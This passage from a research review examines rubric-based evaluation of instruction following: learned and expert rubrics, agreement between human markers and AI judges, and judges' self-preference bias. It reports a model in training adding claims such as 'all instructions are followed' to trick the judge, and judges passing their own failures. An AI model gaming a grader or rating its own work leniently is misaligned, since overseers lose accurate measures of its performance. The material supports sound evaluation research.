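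4. The program finds the pairs that it still gets wrong or only narrowly right. For each of these, a model writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one. The program uses these harder comparisons to add new criteria, and discards those that are redundant or rarely useful.

The total score for a pair is

F = Σᵢ αᵢwᵢzᵢ

where αᵢ is the relevance of criterion i to the request, wᵢ is its general weight and zᵢ is the judge's score from step 2. A positive F favours the first response. The name comes from support vector machines, an older type of classifier that sets its boundary using the cases closest to it.

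After three rounds, the bank held 1,024 criteria. For a new request, the program picks the six most relevant without seeing the responses. Accuracy fell to 73.5% when the model wrote criteria by describing a good response instead of comparing responses, and to 64.3% when all six criteria had equal weight.

No one wrote a rubric by hand, but the method still depends on human work because Sun and colleagues trained it on 36,591 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, which is one of RubricBench's sources. To keep test pairs out of the training data, they removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words with any of their test sets, which was 4.86% of the original 38,459.

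The check should catch copied text, but it does not make the two sets independent. The remaining pairs may still share similar requests, responses from the same models and labels from the same group of people with the other set. A method that learns those people's general preferences would have an advantage on RubricBench that it might not have elsewhere.

Some results suggest this is happening. The method scores 81.5% with only one criterion per request, which is higher than Gemini-3-Flash's score with two human criteria. Coding, science and mathematics make up nearly half of RubricBench, yet criteria specific to those subjects account for only 34 of about 45,700 selections. The method must be judging most of these pairs by general criteria, such as keeping to what the user asked for. These criteria may work especially well on RubricBench because it favours pairs in which the worse response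 is much longer.

On the three general collections, the method averaged 87.2%, almost the same as the 87.0% the judge scored without a rubric. On precise instruction following, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 81.9%, which is the strongest evidence that learned criteria could help with instruction following. However, accuracy on the safety pairs fell by 9 to 11 points.

The learned and human criteria led to different choices on 307 of the 1,147 pairs. The learned criteria were right on 152 of these and the human ones on 155. In one case, a user asked for a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The learned criteria favoured a short reply, while the human rubric favoured a long one with topics the user had not requested. Researchers have found this fault, among others, in expert rubrics. In another case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement.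 The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, but the human rubric required the response to contain the revised text. An instruction-following test has to detect when a response has not done the task at all, but the bank of learned criteria had no criterion for this.

### Refining rubrics without human labels

Rubricon, the system from Handshake AI, generates rubrics without using human preferences or human-written rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues collect responses from a strong model and a weak one. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics, and a judge marks the responses against each. Rubricon then calculates each criterion's edge, which is the strong model's pass rate minus the weak model's, and keeps the rubric with the highest average edge.

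The next stage adds useful criteria from the rejected drafts and checks that the rubric covers everything the prompt asks for. A model also writes deliberately bad responses that the rubric might fail to penalize, and one response meant to satisfy every criterion. A separate reviewer looks for faults and omissions in these responses, and the program turns these findings into new criteria. Finally, the program removes any criterion that the weak model passes noticeably more often than the strong one, or that an evasive response could meet.

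The advantage depends on the strong model being better in every respect that matters. If a more capable model were also more sycophantic and promised refunds more often, the program could delete criterion 6 from the leisure-centre rubric because the weak model would score higher on it.

Tkachenko and colleagues scored responses from eight models with both Rubricon's rubrics and expert ones, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings for each task. The correlation averaged 0.428 over four collections of professional, medical and consumer tasks, up from 0.359 for the first-draft rubrics. This is only moderate agreement, as each of the eight responses typically moves two to three places between the rankings. It is hard to say how much higher the correlation could be, because two experts writing separate rubrics for the same task would not agree perfectly either.

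Rubricon also had expert material for two of the four collections, with step-by-step reasoning for legal and financial tasks and example responses for medical ones. The average for the two collections without this material was 0.405. None of the four collections specifically tests instruction following.

Rubricon scored 59.8% on RubricBench, but this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because Tkachenko and colleagues counted only the 1,760 of 3,441 comparisons in which the two scores differed by more than 0.10 on a scale with a maximum of 1. If the judge had guessed on the rest, its overall accuracy would have been about 55%. Rubricon's elaborate procedure also did barely better than letting an AI agent write rubrics however it liked (59.3%).

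### Learning from expert rubrics

A model can also learn from existing expert rubrics. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) gave a small Qwen model the expert rubrics for the 20 most similar medical questions in HealthBench before it wrote a new one. They then used the generated and expert rubrics to score one physician-written response to each of 300 questions. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.426 with no examples to 0.545. Rubrics for randomly chosen questions raised it only to 0.466, so the similarity of the questions mattered. These correlations compare scores across questions, whereas Rubricon's compare several responses to the same task, so the higher figure doesn't mean that RubricRAG is better.

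Similar examples have helped less in other experiments. Tkachenko and colleagues saw no improvement when they gave examples to GPT-5.1. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) tested RubricRAG on 230 pairs from RubricBench, using the human rubrics for the other 917 requests as examples. RubricRAG reached 50.7%, compared with 47.1% for a model with no examples and 75.1% for the human rubrics.

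Deng and colleagues suggest that rubrics from similar requests can be misleading. Suppose a user wants a hotel for two nights for at most $300 in total, including fees. The rubric for another hotel request might set a limit of $300 per night and omit fees. A rubric for a restaurant booking could be more useful if it requires the total to include the service charge. Their method, RubricDuo, therefore sorts old criteria by what they check, such as whether a price includes every charge, and finds relevant ones from any topic. It scored 53.3%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap.

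When Deng and colleagues replaced Qwen3.7-flash with Qwen3.8-flash as the rubric writer, accuracy without any examples rose from 47.1% to 54.9%. RubricDuo then added only one more point. Human rubrics were still 20 points ahead with the same judge, but the gap between human and model-written rubrics depends on the model, and figures from March 2026 may already overstate it.

Of these efforts, only AdvancedIF focuses on instruction following. It trained Llama 4 Maverick on expert-written pairs of prompts and rubrics, then compared the model's rubrics for new prompts with those written by experts. Training raised the model's F1 score from 0.639 to 0.790. If precision and recall were equal, a typical AdvancedIF rubric of 7.6 criteria would still omit one or two of the expert's criteria and include about as many that the expert did not write.

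Even the untrained model did far better than the methods in RubricBench, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.38. This fits with the smaller gap for instruction following, though part of the difference may come from how strictly each team matched criteria. F1 also doesn't measure whether models would get the same scores or rankings if AdvancedIF used generated rubrics.

He and colleagues used the generator to write rubrics for about 10,000 training prompts, which could save experts a lot of time. Training a generator just to build a test would make little sense, because the training used many more expert rubrics than AdvancedIF contains. A generator that worked on many kinds of request could be worth training, but the training may not carry over that well. *RubricArmor* (2026) compares several rubric generators on nine evaluation sets. The trained ones did well on difficult chat questions,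 but on average they scored lower than a model that simply wrote a rubric from the request, and they were especially weak on mathematics and safety.

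## How reliably people and judges mark answers

A marker who misapplies a good rubric still gives a wrong score. Zhang and colleagues saw judges do this even with human-written criteria, and people make mistakes too. On clearly worded criteria, the best judges now match a human answer key almost as often as trained annotators do, and sometimes just as often.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest way to compare two markers is to count how often they agree, but this reveals little about their reliability when most verdicts are the same. For *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from records of AI agents at work, people gave two ratings to each of 84 responses and passed only 16.7%. They agreed with each other 81.0% of the time, while someone who failed every response without reading it would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time.

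Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this case pₑ is 0.833² + 0.167², or about 0.72, and kappa is 0.31. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Balanced accuracy serves a similar purpose when there is an answer key. It averages the share of met criteria that the marker passes and the share of unmet criteria that the marker fails, so a marker that fails everything scores 50%.

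### How often people agree

People agree well on simple instruction-following criteria. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked responses to 141 English prompts from InFoBench and ComplexBench, choosing "yes", "partial" or "no" for each criterion. All three marked responses to only a tenth of the prompts. On this shared sample, a version of kappa for more than two annotators was 0.88, which implies raw agreement of about 97% if the sample had the same mix of verdicts as the whole set.

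Longer material is harder to mark. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected two independent sets of human verdicts on research reports and records of coding sessions. The two sets agreed on 90.4% of 2,458 criteria. The work took about 500 hours, or roughly six minutes per verdict. Ordinary annotators and rubrics would probably produce less agreement, because Peng and colleagues hired only teams that scored above 90% in a trial and removed ambiguous criteria beforehand.

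Physicians agree much less about medical advice. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Non-experts are even less reliable on specialist work. Tkachenko and colleagues re-marked 367 criteria from ProfBench, a test of professional knowledge, and matched the experts' verdicts only 64.0% of the time.

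| What people marked | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Single instruction-following requests | about 97% | 0.88 |
| Research reports and coding sessions | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| Medical advice, by physicians | about 78% | about 0.38 |
| Records of agents at work | 81.0% | 0.31 |
| Professional tasks, non-experts against experts | 64.0% | 0.28 |

The physicians' kappa is estimated from their 77% pass rate. Only the first row is about ordinary instruction following, and no row covers long conversations like those in AdvancedIF.

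Borgohain and Mariathas found that a few strict or lenient physicians accounted for little of the disagreement among physicians. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variation, and the rest depended on the particular case.

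When a case lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians can apparently agree that a response handled an uncertain question well if they know what the patient was asking. But unclear cases explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer wording would reduce disagreement only slightly.

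### People and judges on the same criteria

Peng and colleagues also ran 18 models on their 2,458 criteria. They made the answer key from the two sets of human verdicts, rechecking the evidence wherever the two differed. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Marker | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
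| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The comparison favours the people because their own verdicts were used to make the key. Two markers who agree on 90.4% of verdicts would average 95.2% raw accuracy against the key if every dispute were settled in favour of one of them, no matter how many mistakes they shared. A judge's verdicts were not used to make the key, so a judge that ties with the people may well be the better marker.

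The judges' two main kinds of mistake were passing responses that only partly met a criterion and adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one example, a system prompt told an assistant never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When the user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. The criterion was that the response should not quote or paraphrase the system prompt, but the judge passed it because the assistant had kept the key secret.

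The three judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly made errors on different items. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16% for research reports and 21% for coding sessions. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding sessions, while the other two tended to overlook missing steps. A model's score therefore depends partly on which judge marks its answers, even when the judges are about equally accurate. Running one judge three to five times and taking the majority verdict helped, but further runs added little because they can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

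A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times on ProfBench, and its verdicts agreed with one another on 97.2% of criteria. On the 367 criteria that the researchers re-marked themselves, it matched the experts 72.5% of the time, while the researchers matched them 64.0% of the time. GPT-4 had similarly done better than crowd workers on InFoBench. A judge may therefore be a better choice than people without the relevant expertise.

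### Contested verdicts in RubricEval

The first test of judges for instruction following, LLMBar (2023), used pairs of whole responses, one of which subtly departed from the instruction. *RubricEval*, from March 2026, tests verdicts on single criteria. People wrote or checked the criteria, but the 3,486 reference verdicts come from models:

1. Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) marked whole rubrics, 20,685 criteria in all. The researchers discarded every criterion on which the four agreed.
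2. The same judges marked each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. Where they now agreed, their verdict became the reference for the Easy set, which has 2,034 items.
3. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and settled the remaining disputes. Where these two agreed, their verdict became the reference for the Hard set, which has 1,452 items. The researchers discarded the rest.

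The researchers chose this procedure using 506 examples that two people had marked. Half were original responses and half were versions that GPT-4.1 had edited to reverse the verdict. Two people later checked 160 of the final verdicts and agreed with 85.0% of them (kappa 0.70). If these two were always right, a flawless judge would score only about 85% on the benchmark.

The table shows the balanced accuracy of some of the 18 judges tested.

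| Judge | Easy | Hard | Role in making the reference verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8% | Settled disputes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% | None |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% | None |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% | None |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1% | One of the four judges |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% | One of the four judges |
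| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | – | None |

The Hard scores are low, but they describe unusually contested criteria. The whole benchmark covers only a sixth of the criteria that the researchers started with. The Hard set also puts the four judges whose disagreements defined it at a disadvantage. On every item, at least one of the four was wrong, so their average accuracy can't exceed 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score therefore can't be compared fairly with Gemini 3 Pro's. The set gives o3 an advantage, because o3 had endorsed every reference verdict in it. Even so, o3 scored only 84.8% when it marked the same items without the other judges' reasons.

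The judges were weakest on criteria that need interpretation, such as whether a response stays on topic, completes the task or keeps to an assigned persona. Most also had trouble checking a required format, which a program can often do better. o3-mini, the judge AdvancedIF uses, was right on 88.6% of criteria about quantities but only 74.2% of those about consistency with earlier turns, which is one of the main abilities AdvancedIF tests.

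Judges did better when they marked one criterion at a time. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% this way, compared with 70.4% when it marked a whole rubric at once. Part of that gain is circular, because GPT-4.1's one-at-a-time verdicts had helped to set the Easy references. But Qwen2.5-32B, whose verdicts had not been used to set them, also gained more than 7 points. Peng and colleagues independently found that, in coding sessions, every model they tested was less accurate when it marked four or five criteria together. The prompt published with AdvancedIF gives the judge the whole rubric at once, which is cheaper but probably less accurate.

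A benchmark score can depend heavily on the judge and the marking method. In *RubricEval*, three judges marked the same responses from a small Qwen model to CFBench prompts. When the judges marked whole rubrics without reasoning, the model scored 55% with GPT-5.1 and 80% with GPT-4o. When they marked criteria separately, with reasoning, the scores ranged only from 62% to 74%.

### AdvancedIF's expert-marked set

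He and colleagues compared judges with human experts on more typical material. The experts marked each criterion and explained their marks. For example, one prompt asked for a list of hikes with headers in bold, italics and underlining, and the expert marked that criterion as failed because the headers were only bold.

About 5,000 prompts with expert verdicts served to train Llama 4 Maverick to imitate the experts. On about 14,000 more, the model earned a reward for each verdict that matched theirs. He and colleagues then tested it on separate prompts:

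| Judge | Criteria marked correctly | F1 on failed criteria | Prompt-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 84.6% | 0.506 | 0.515 |
| After imitation | 83.6% | 0.535 | 0.656 |
| After imitation and rewards | 84.8% | 0.591 | 0.728 |
| o3-mini | 86.4% | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.6% | 0.685 | 0.740 |

The last column uses a deliberately strict measure. He and colleagues count a prompt as correct only if the judge gets every criterion right. They also average the F1 scores for passes and failures, so the rarer failures count as much as the passes.

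Small errors compound across a prompt's criteria, as they do in all-or-nothing scores. If each prompt has seven criteria and errors are independent, a judge that marks 95% of criteria correctly gets all seven right on about 70% of prompts (0.95⁷). At o3-mini's actual accuracy of 86.4%, that share falls to about 36%.

That 36% is hard to reconcile with o3-mini's prompt-level F1 of 0.706, although the two measures differ. One possible explanation is that the errors cluster on a few difficult prompts. Another is that the F1 counts an overall verdict as correct even when the reason for it is wrong. For example, an expert might fail the leisure-centre email for an exclamation mark while the judge fails it for grovelling, and both would give it zero.

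Training on expert verdicts had a narrower effect than the rise from 0.515 to 0.728 suggests, since the share of criteria marked correctly barely changed. The trained judge became better at identifying failures, but it wrongly failed more good responses or missed failures elsewhere. It still did worse than o3-mini on the measures for single criteria. He and colleagues do not report how often two experts agree on these verdicts, so it is unclear how close Gemini 3 Pro's 87.6% is to the best possible result.

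Judges' errors can also get worse when a model is trained against the judge. Early in their training runs, He and colleagues saw the model add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which led the judge to pass them wrongly. They trained a more robust judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one of which penalises such claims. Ordinary agreement figures may not reveal this weakness, because the test set may not include responses that exploit it.

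### Faults in human-written criteria

A wrong verdict sometimes results from a flawed criterion. Mehta and colleagues check for such flaws by testing each ComplexConstraints criterion on a judge twice, first with a reference response and then with a version that the author has edited to reverse the correct verdict. If the judge and the author disagree, the author revises any ambiguous wording.

One criterion is that the leisure-centre email should apologise without grovelling. To test the judge on this, the author might first check that it passes an email with a brief apology, then add four more apologies and check that the judge fails the edited version. The second check is needed because a judge that passed everything would agree with the author on any good response.

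The procedure has also led to some general rules. Authors put the correct answer into any factual criterion, so that the judge doesn't have to recall it, and they split criteria that are too broad to mark reliably.

Two responses are a small test, however. If errors are independent, a judge that misreads a criterion on one response in ten would still pass both checks 81% of the time. The rewording may also work only for the judge used in the checks, since Peng and colleagues found that leading judges make different mistakes. Mehta and colleagues do not report agreement rates before and after calibration, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

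There is better evidence that human-written criteria need checking. Before building their benchmark, Peng and colleagues reviewed criteria from sources that people had already validated, and removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One type they removed required the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date. If 6% of all criteria had such faults, independently of one another, about 35% of seven-criterion rubrics and 71% of 20-criterion rubrics would contain at least one faulty criterion.

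Experts often need several attempts to word marking criteria well. For *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model flagged possible faults in expert-written criteria, such as two requirements in one, and an expert then kept, rewrote, split, merged or deleted each flagged criterion. Rubrics typically needed two or three rounds of this review. Tkachenko and colleagues left ProfBench's chemistry questions out of their experiments because the experts' criteria were vague or hedged, and were inconsistent about numerical precision.

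Code checks can also be faulty. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* describes an IFEval prompt that requires the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including its commas, while using no commas. Another requires at least four "#" characters, but the original checker could count only letters.

### What human agreement can certify

Developers often defend a judge by saying that it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, which is a weak guarantee when people disagree a lot. If two physicians marked every HealthBench case and disagreed on 22.5% of them, even the best possible judge would match an individual physician at most 88.75% of the time on average, because any verdict on a disputed case matches exactly one of the two.

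Suppose a judge matches an individual physician 77.5% of the time, as often as the other physician does. Cases where the physicians disagree contribute 11.25 points of this, and cases where they agree contribute the other 66.25. The judge therefore contradicted both physicians on 11.25% of all cases, or about one in seven of those where they agreed. A developer should separately report accuracy on the cases where the physicians agree, because the judge's errors there are the clearest.

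Judges tend to agree with people more where people agree with each other, as Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, a study of essay scoring and InFoBench. High average agreement can therefore come mostly from easy criteria.

The human verdicts also have to be independent. In *DoGBench* (2026), a test of software documentation, a judge matched the human reference on 93.9% of 330 criteria. But one of the paper's authors had settled disagreements in that reference after review, and the paper warns that the figure does not measure blinded agreement between two people.

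Annotators who consult a language model create a similar problem. Two people who ask the same model for help may agree because they repeat its mistakes, and a judge based on that model would then look more accurate than it is. Some help is less risky, as in *MCJudgeBench*, where GPT-5 mini suggested each criterion's type and people corrected its suggestions, but people decided whether the responses met the criteria. Scale AI barred its prompt writers from using models, and a team that wants independent verdicts would need a similar rule for its markers.

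Agreement is also easier if a test leaves out matters of taste. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, asks for criteria on which most readers would give the same verdict. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on subjective preferences. Either rule might exclude the criterion about grovelling, even though the manager cares about it.

Even perfect agreement on the remaining criteria would show only that they are clear. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's human-written answers did not score highly on its expert-written rubrics. Agreement among markers could not show whether the answers were poor or the rubrics demanded more than a good answer needs.

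## Whether judges favour their own outputs

A judge that is more lenient towards its own responses can rank models in the wrong order. So can a judge with family bias, which is leniency towards other models from its own family. Researchers have found both, but the measured effect on instruction following is small, and some of what early studies counted as favouritism was just difficulty in telling good responses from bad ones.

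### Separating bias from quality

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models could recognise their own news summaries and also scored them higher than other models' summaries. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it tended to favour them. But the study compared the scores a judge gave its own summaries with those it gave other models' summaries, so a model that wrote better summaries would have looked biased even if it scored fairly.

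To remove this confusion, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, added outside judges. They had two models compare each other's responses, then had three other models vote on the same pairs. Their measure, the DBG score, is:

DBG score = share of pairs the judge awards to itself − share the outside models award to it

When Qwen2.5-72B compared its responses with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it picked its own 52.3% of the time. Llama picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time, and the outside models picked Qwen's 54.5% of the time. Compared with the outside models, Qwen slightly underrated its own responses and Llama overrated its own, although Qwen would look biased if compared only with Llama.

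The outside models are only a rough guide to quality, since they agreed with people on 74% of a sample of pairs. The measure also makes a judge look biased if the judge can't tell good responses from bad. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, had a DBG score of 41.7 points. If such a model's responses are better in 8% of pairs and it picks winners at random, it will choose its own responses 50% of the time and score 42 points without any favouritism.

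Human ratings are another way to account for quality. For *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators rated 5,364 responses from nine models on qualities such as completeness and conciseness. The same nine models then rated the responses, and the researchers fitted this regression:

Rating by judge j = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ(own response) + λ(same family) + η + error

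S is the average human rating. The terms δⱼ and βⱼ allow for a judge that is stricter than people or follows their ratings only loosely, and η adjusts for the quality being rated. With these adjustments, γⱼ measures the extra score a judge gives its own outputs, and λ measures the extra score it gives the outputs of related models.

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs and those of other models in their families. Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs lower, especially for faithfulness to the source text. The self-preference was small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can be only 0.02, which is about the size of the self-preference.

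The human ratings were noisy, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.28. A regression on noisy ratings corrects for only part of the difference in quality, and the rest can look like self-preference in strong models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with ratings from unrelated models, which makes noise less likely to explain the whole effect.

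### A test with known answers

On IFEval, a program determines which criteria a response has failed, so measuring bias does not require anyone's opinion of quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models respond to its prompts and then mark all the responses, one criterion at a time. They measured self-preference with a ratio:

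Self-preference ratio = share of its own failed criteria that a judge passes / share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

A ratio of 1 means the judge shows no self-preference, though it may be equally lenient to all models. A ratio of 1.5 means it wrongly passes its own failures 1.5 times as often as other models' failures. The table shows seven of the 12 judges.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | 95% interval |
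|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 14.9% | 1.47 | 0.48 to 2.53 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 21 of 87 (24.1%) | 18.5% | 1.30 | 0.81 to 1.85 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 52 of 65 (80.0%) | 61.7% | 1.30 | 1.11 to 1.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44 of 96 (45.8%) | 39.8% | 1.15 | 0.88 to 1.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53 of 67 (79.1%) | 70.6% | 1.12 | 0.98 to 1.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94 of 99 (94.9%) | 87.6% | 1.08 | 1.02 to 1.14 |
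| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 of 64 (35.9%) | 36.6% | 0.98 | 0.64 to 1.32 |

Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but Pombal and colleagues call only two of the results statistically significant. GPT-5 has the highest ratio, but its result is among the least certain. It passed seven of its own 32 failures. At the rate it passed other models' failures, it would have passed about five, a difference of two verdicts on a test with 834 criteria.

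The consistent direction of the ratios is better evidence of bias than any single ratio. If the judges were unbiased and their results independent, 11 or more of the ratios would exceed 1 only about three times in a thousand. The true probability is higher because all the judges marked the same responses, so their results are not independent.

The ratio is a poor guide to the size of the bias. Qwen has a lower ratio than GPT-5, but it passed its own failures 18 percentage points more often than other models' failures, compared with 7 points for GPT-5. Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of other models', so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own. The gap between the two pass rates averages 5.7 percentage points across all 12 judges.

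### What the bias does to a score

A lenient judge can raise a model's score only on the criteria the model fails. Suppose a model fails 10% of its criteria, about the average on IFEval. If an unrelated judge wrongly passes 10% of those failures, the reported pass rate is 91%. If the model judges its own work and wrongly passes 15% of its failures, the rate is 91.5%. The next table extends this example to stronger models and to all-or-nothing scores on rubrics of 20 criteria. It assumes that failures are independent and that the judge never fails a criterion the response meets.

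| Criteria failed | Pass rate, unrelated judge | Pass rate, own judge | All-or-nothing, unrelated judge | All-or-nothing, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.0% | 91.5% | 15.2% | 16.9% |
| 5% | 95.5% | 95.8% | 39.8% | 42.0% |
| 2% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 69.5% | 71.0% |

The criterion pass rate rises by at most half a point, and the all-or-nothing score rises by 1.4 to 2.1 points. Increases this small could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models but would not make a weak model look strong.

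The same method can help show how far to trust a leaderboard. On AdvancedIF, where the judge is a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 2.5 points. For family bias to explain the whole lead, the judge would have to pass about 25% of Gemini's failures and 10% of Claude's, assuming a response must meet every criterion in a rubric of average length. That gap is smaller than Qwen's on IFEval but much larger than the average gap, so bias alone probably doesn't explain the lead.

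### Larger effects on code and medical advice

Pombal and colleagues found much larger ratios on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Each criterion was one test case, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass it. GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 128 of the 337 test cases that its own programs failed (38%), but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs failed, a ratio of 20. The ratio is high partly because 1.9% is so low, but 38% is a high error rate in itself. Wrongly passing its own failures adds about 2 points to GPT-5's share of test cases passed.

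GPT-5's failures might be harder to detect because a strong programmer makes subtler mistakes. To check this, the researchers grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups they report and 7 in the next, but zero in the easiest. On test cases that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12, depending on the other model.

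These checks make subtle mistakes a less likely explanation, but they don't prove favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it in the same way when marking, and so pass its own wrong answer. Either cause inflates the score, but telling the model to be impartial would not correct a misunderstanding.

No program can mark HealthBench, the third test in the study, so the researchers treated the majority vote of five models as the correct verdict. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, relative to how it treated the other models. The vote included another OpenAI model, which may have hidden some of the bias. When that model was left out, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67.

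The largest shift on HealthBench, nearly 11 points, came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that few people would choose as a judge. Both Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so part of that shift reflects something other than self-preference. Llama 4 Maverick judged its own outputs more harshly than those of other models, with a ratio of 0.71. Self-preference was no greater on criteria about instruction following than on those about accuracy, but it was greater on criteria about emergency referrals.

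Newer models show the bias too. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model answered the questions, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was nearly three places.

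The method slightly overstates how much judges favour their own answers. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the others down, which lowers the outside rankings used for comparison. If all eight judges were equally biased, this effect would account for about an eighth of the 1.22 places.

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer would have given a very different picture of self-preference from comparing its ranking of itself with the other judges' rankings. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, so most of that high placement was deserved. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above only 18.8% of its competitors, but it still ranked itself a third of a place higher than the other judges did.

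Scores and rankings can give opposite answers on whether a judge favours its own outputs. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers three-quarters of a point lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. Terra was probably a strict scorer in general, so its raw scores alone would make it look biased against itself.

The physicians' review of these answers is incomplete, so the other judges are the only standard of comparison. A judge with an unusual but defensible preference, such as for short answers, would rank its own answers highly because it writes answers of that kind.

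### How much is really uncertainty

Judges make more mistakes on hard questions, including questions that they answered badly themselves. If a judge is guessing, it will often pick its own inferior response, but it might pick another model's inferior response just as often. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the author:

1. Find a prompt on which the judge's own response is worse than a reference response.
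2. Record the probability that the judge picks its own response anyway.
3. Replace its response with one from another model that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

Only bias that exceeds the control counts as self-preference. When the researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, 51% of the results remained statistically significant. On average, only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded the control.

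The results changed the most for Panickssery and colleagues' summaries. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 had a 49% chance of picking its own inferior summaries and a 67% chance of picking other models' inferior summaries. By this measure, GPT-4 was biased against itself, although the 49% alone looks like a serious bias in its own favour. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model with the 41.7-point DBG score, was apparently guessing, since it picked its own inferior responses and other models' about equally often, both close to half the time.

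The control did not remove all self-preference. AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, is the closest of these tests to instruction following. Three of the eight judges tested on it, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer, showed no self-preference after the correction. The other five still favoured their own inferior responses by 5 to 23 points. These are older models, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and other models decided which response was better, so current judges may not show self-preference of the same size.

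This result helps explain a disagreement about whether better judges are fairer. Chen and colleagues found that larger models were less biased, but their measure counts a small model's guessing as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues corrected for uncertainty and found that larger models tended to be more biased.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also found that strong models were not reliably fairer judges. They compared 20 models on pairs of responses of nearly equal quality. Two other models scored each response, and the average scores of the responses in a pair could differ by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. The two scoring models differed from each other by an average of 0.54 points on the same response, so some of the pairs were probably less equal than they looked.

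The ratio used on IFEval compares how a judge treats its own outputs with how it treats those of other models, so general leniency cannot explain the result. But each model fails different criteria, and the judge's own failures may be the hardest for it to mark. Pombal and colleagues compared failures on the same criteria for GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench and HealthBench, but not on IFEval, so part of the 5.7-point average gap could come from differences in how hard the failures are to mark.

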